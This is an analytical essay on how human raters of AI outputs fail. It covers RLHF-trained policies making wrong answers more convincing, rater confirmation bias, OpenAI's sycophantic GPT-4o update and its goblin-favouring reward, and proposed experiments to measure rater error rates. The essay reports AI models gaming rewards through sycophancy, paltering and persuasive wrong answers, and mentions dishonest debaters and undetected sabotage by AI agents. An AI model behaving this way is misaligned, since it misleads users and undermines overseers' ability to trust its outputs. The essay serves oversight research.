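They blame the missing text for the original reward hacking, but their results don't fully support this. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the proxy reward rose. The new base model or the step-by-step reasoning may have been enough to prevent the decline.

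The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, and they looked only briefly at the programming task, where the training program cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if such issues explained most of the programming result.

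Wen and colleagues reply there that truncation is common in training software and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates a rater who has no time to read it. The second point is reasonable for a three-minute review, but it doesn't explain why the passage should also be hidden from the policy.

The human verdicts still show that training can make a policy's wrong answers much more convincing, though the critique makes it doubtful that ordinary training would have so large an effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some later evidence in the same direction. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's answers the top rating. On one benchmark, its answers also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Approval and misleading language rose together, but this does not establish that the evaluators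 came to believe anything false.

### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

Giving raters more time may not correct their errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found that people who spent about 20 minutes researching a model's answer tended to become more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and favor evidence for what one already believes, which in this case was that the model was probably right.

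They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants went through three steps:

1. They estimated the probability that each answer was correct.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then estimated again. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. Its actual score was 75%.
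3. They researched the question online without using AI and gave a final estimate.

Half the participants also received research questions written by GPT-4. The questions didn't help, since final accuracy was 73% with them and 74% without. For problems GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested questions would have led a non-expert in a useful direction.

Some participants said they thought GPT-4 was right because they had found nothing to contradict it. A later group, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer, also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

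The extended version of *Confirmation Bias* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment in which 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 in a chat. On average, their confidence in the model's answer rose by 1.51 in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), when the answer was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. For someone who started at 50%, these shifts would raise confidence to 82% and 69%. People could therefore partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but the wrong ones still persuaded them.

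Showing participants the model's arguments for both answers before the chat reduced the average shift from 1.60 to 1.07. These participants did better on questions the model had got wrong, but not significantly better overall. Telling participants about a possible bonus made no significant difference.

In the main experiment, final accuracy was close to GPT-4's own 75%, but this is weak evidence of how often people caught its mistakes. A rater who accepts everything GPT-4 writes is right 75% of the time and has a false-positive rate of 100%. A rater who accepts 85% of its right answers and 55% of its wrong ones is also right 75% of the time.

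Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. Their scores averaged 73% but ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of the ten scored higher than all 106 main participants. Seeing the answers may have pulled people toward GPT-4's level of accuracy. However, the group was small, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random.

The experiment can't fully separate confirmation bias from an honest reading of misleading evidence, because all 106 participants saw GPT-4's answer before they began their research. A cleaner test would randomly assign raters to do their research before or after seeing the answer.

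Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a more optimistic experiment from 2022 by Samuel Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, people chatting with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This improves the combined score as long as people know things the model does not, but it involves little checking of the model's answers.

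The message counts fit this explanation but don't prove it, since difficult questions could lead to both longer chats and more mistakes. On questions about long stories, the number of messages was not significantly related to accuracy.

Asking raters to double-check their verdicts may not help much either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. In a separate experiment with reward models, Wu had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the training labels to halve the reward signal, while the models' accuracy at choosing between two answers hardly changed. A standard accuracy test could therefore miss a lot of damage from unreliable labels.

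### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic GPT-4o update shows how a grader's flaw can get past a large company's tests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

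This can happen without any grader changing. Suppose flattery lowers the main reward by 1 point and raises the user-feedback reward by 2. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and user feedback has a weight of 0.2, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, flattery raises it by 0.2 points. An auditor who tests each grader alone would get the same results in both cases, so the combined reward needs its own test.

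OpenAI's standard evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, as did A/B tests in which a small number of users tried the new version. Its safety evaluations focused mainly on harm by malicious users. In hands-on testing, some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy as a problem.

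OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no pre-release evaluation tracked it. The company also had research under way on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made this work part of its release process. A blind-spot map would have listed sycophancy as a known flaw with no estimated error rate.

OpenAI released the update based on the positive user results and began withdrawing it three days later. The A/B tests were a weak check on the new reward because they relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings. If users overrate flattery, a more flattering model will do well on both. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish training runs that isolated each change, so it remains uncertain how much the new reward contributed.

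After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

### A reward for goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second case, involving a preference that OpenAI had not known about. Its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but the habit became more noticeable in GPT-5.4.

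OpenAI traced ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so they were about 78 times as common per response as in other responses. Investigators then compared training outputs with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" on the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with either word.

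The comparison resembles the tests for general biases described earlier, except that nobody rewrote the outputs to change only one word. Someone could have run it before training if they had thought to check those words. An automated search might also have found the preference if enough sampled answers mentioned such creatures.

The habit spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI had also used some model-written answers as examples in later training, which probably reinforced the habit. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality and removed the reward. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it showed the same tendency. An estimate of the grader's blind spots based only on the prompts where it was used would have understated how far their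 effects could spread.

In one case the audit had no test for a known risk, and in the other it missed a preference nobody had listed. These two cases can't show how often audits miss something. Both come from the same company, and people noticed the behavior partly because it was so conspicuous. Wrong answers that had only become more convincing would probably attract fewer complaints.

Counting known failures would not give a usable estimate of how often updates have serious gaps. OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Even if exactly one of the five had a serious gap, a 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from below 1% to 72%. The count would also be wrong if the other updates had undiscovered flaws. To get a usable estimate, a laboratory would have to audit its graders before a long series of training runs, then examine every resulting model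 in the same way, including models that nobody complained about.

*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method OpenAI has since developed to estimate a model's behavior before release by having it respond to past conversations. In 8 of 11 cases where the rate of a behavior had changed by at least half, the method was more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate would continue. It was also more accurate than tests with deliberately difficult prompts in all four such comparisons.

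Simulating deployment gives a more realistic sample of prompts, but someone still has to recognize the bad behavior. OpenAI's *Deployment simulation* tracked 20 categories of undesired behavior and also looked for new kinds of misalignment. Because the simulation tests a model that has already been trained, it can prevent a bad release but not the training that caused the problem.

### How to measure human error rates

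The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has set out research questions about human judges in AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda. It assumes that an answer has a true quality that could in theory be known, and that the model knows more about the task than its judges do. The questions include:

- whether to give more weight to verdicts from confident or well-calibrated raters;
- whether pooling verdicts, or letting raters discuss them first, makes training signals more accurate;
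- when extra time helps, and whether people can tell which answers deserve it;
- which questions people should ask a model to find out whether it is right;
- whether people rely too much or too little on help from weaker AI models;
- whether people can tell who is right when one copy of a model criticizes another's argument.

Weighting judgments by confidence could backfire, because Wen and colleagues' raters more often accepted wrong reading answers with 100% confidence after the model was trained. Pooling judgments could backfire too. If five raters accepted wrong answers independently and at the same rate, a majority vote would lower the false positive rate from 41% to 33% before training but raise it from 65% to 76% afterward.

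AISI also wants more trials of debate and other oversight methods with human participants. In earlier trials at OpenAI, dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Another concern is that auditors watching for sabotage by AI agents may miss it because it is rare, similar to the prevalence effect. AISI offered grants of up to £1 million through *The Alignment Project*, which is now closed to applications.

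An experiment that produced error rates for a blind-spot map could work as follows:

1. Choose tasks on which a program or experts with unlimited time can establish the right answer.
2. Collect human verdicts on the starting policy's answers, train a policy on those verdicts and save copies of it at several stages.
3. Give new raters a random mixture of answers from every stage, with the instructions and time limits of ordinary grading.
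4. Calculate a separate false-positive rate for each kind of flaw at each stage.
5. Test the original raters at the beginning and end on matched sets of answers from the starting policy.

The last step checks whether the answers or the raters have changed. If the original raters become more likely to accept the same kinds of wrong answer, working with the model has changed their judgment. If they become more likely to accept wrong answers only among the later ones, the policy has learned to write more convincing wrong answers. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Recchia and colleagues tested whether raters' standards drift over months of such work.

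The cost depends on the precision required. Estimating a false-positive rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 384 different wrong answers, each judged once. At the $17.50 per question that Recchia and colleagues paid, that comes to about $6,700 for each kind of flaw at each stage. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 wrong answers, which would cost roughly $52,500 and require roughly 1,000 hours of work.

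Adding raters is no substitute for adding answers, as with repeated reviews of one planted flaw. The 106 participants in the main confirmation-bias experiment gave nearly 1,300 verdicts on only 12 different wrong answers. Verdicts varied much more between questions than between people, with standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 in log-odds, respectively. An auditor with a fixed budget would usually learn more by testing more wrong answers with fewer people judging each one.
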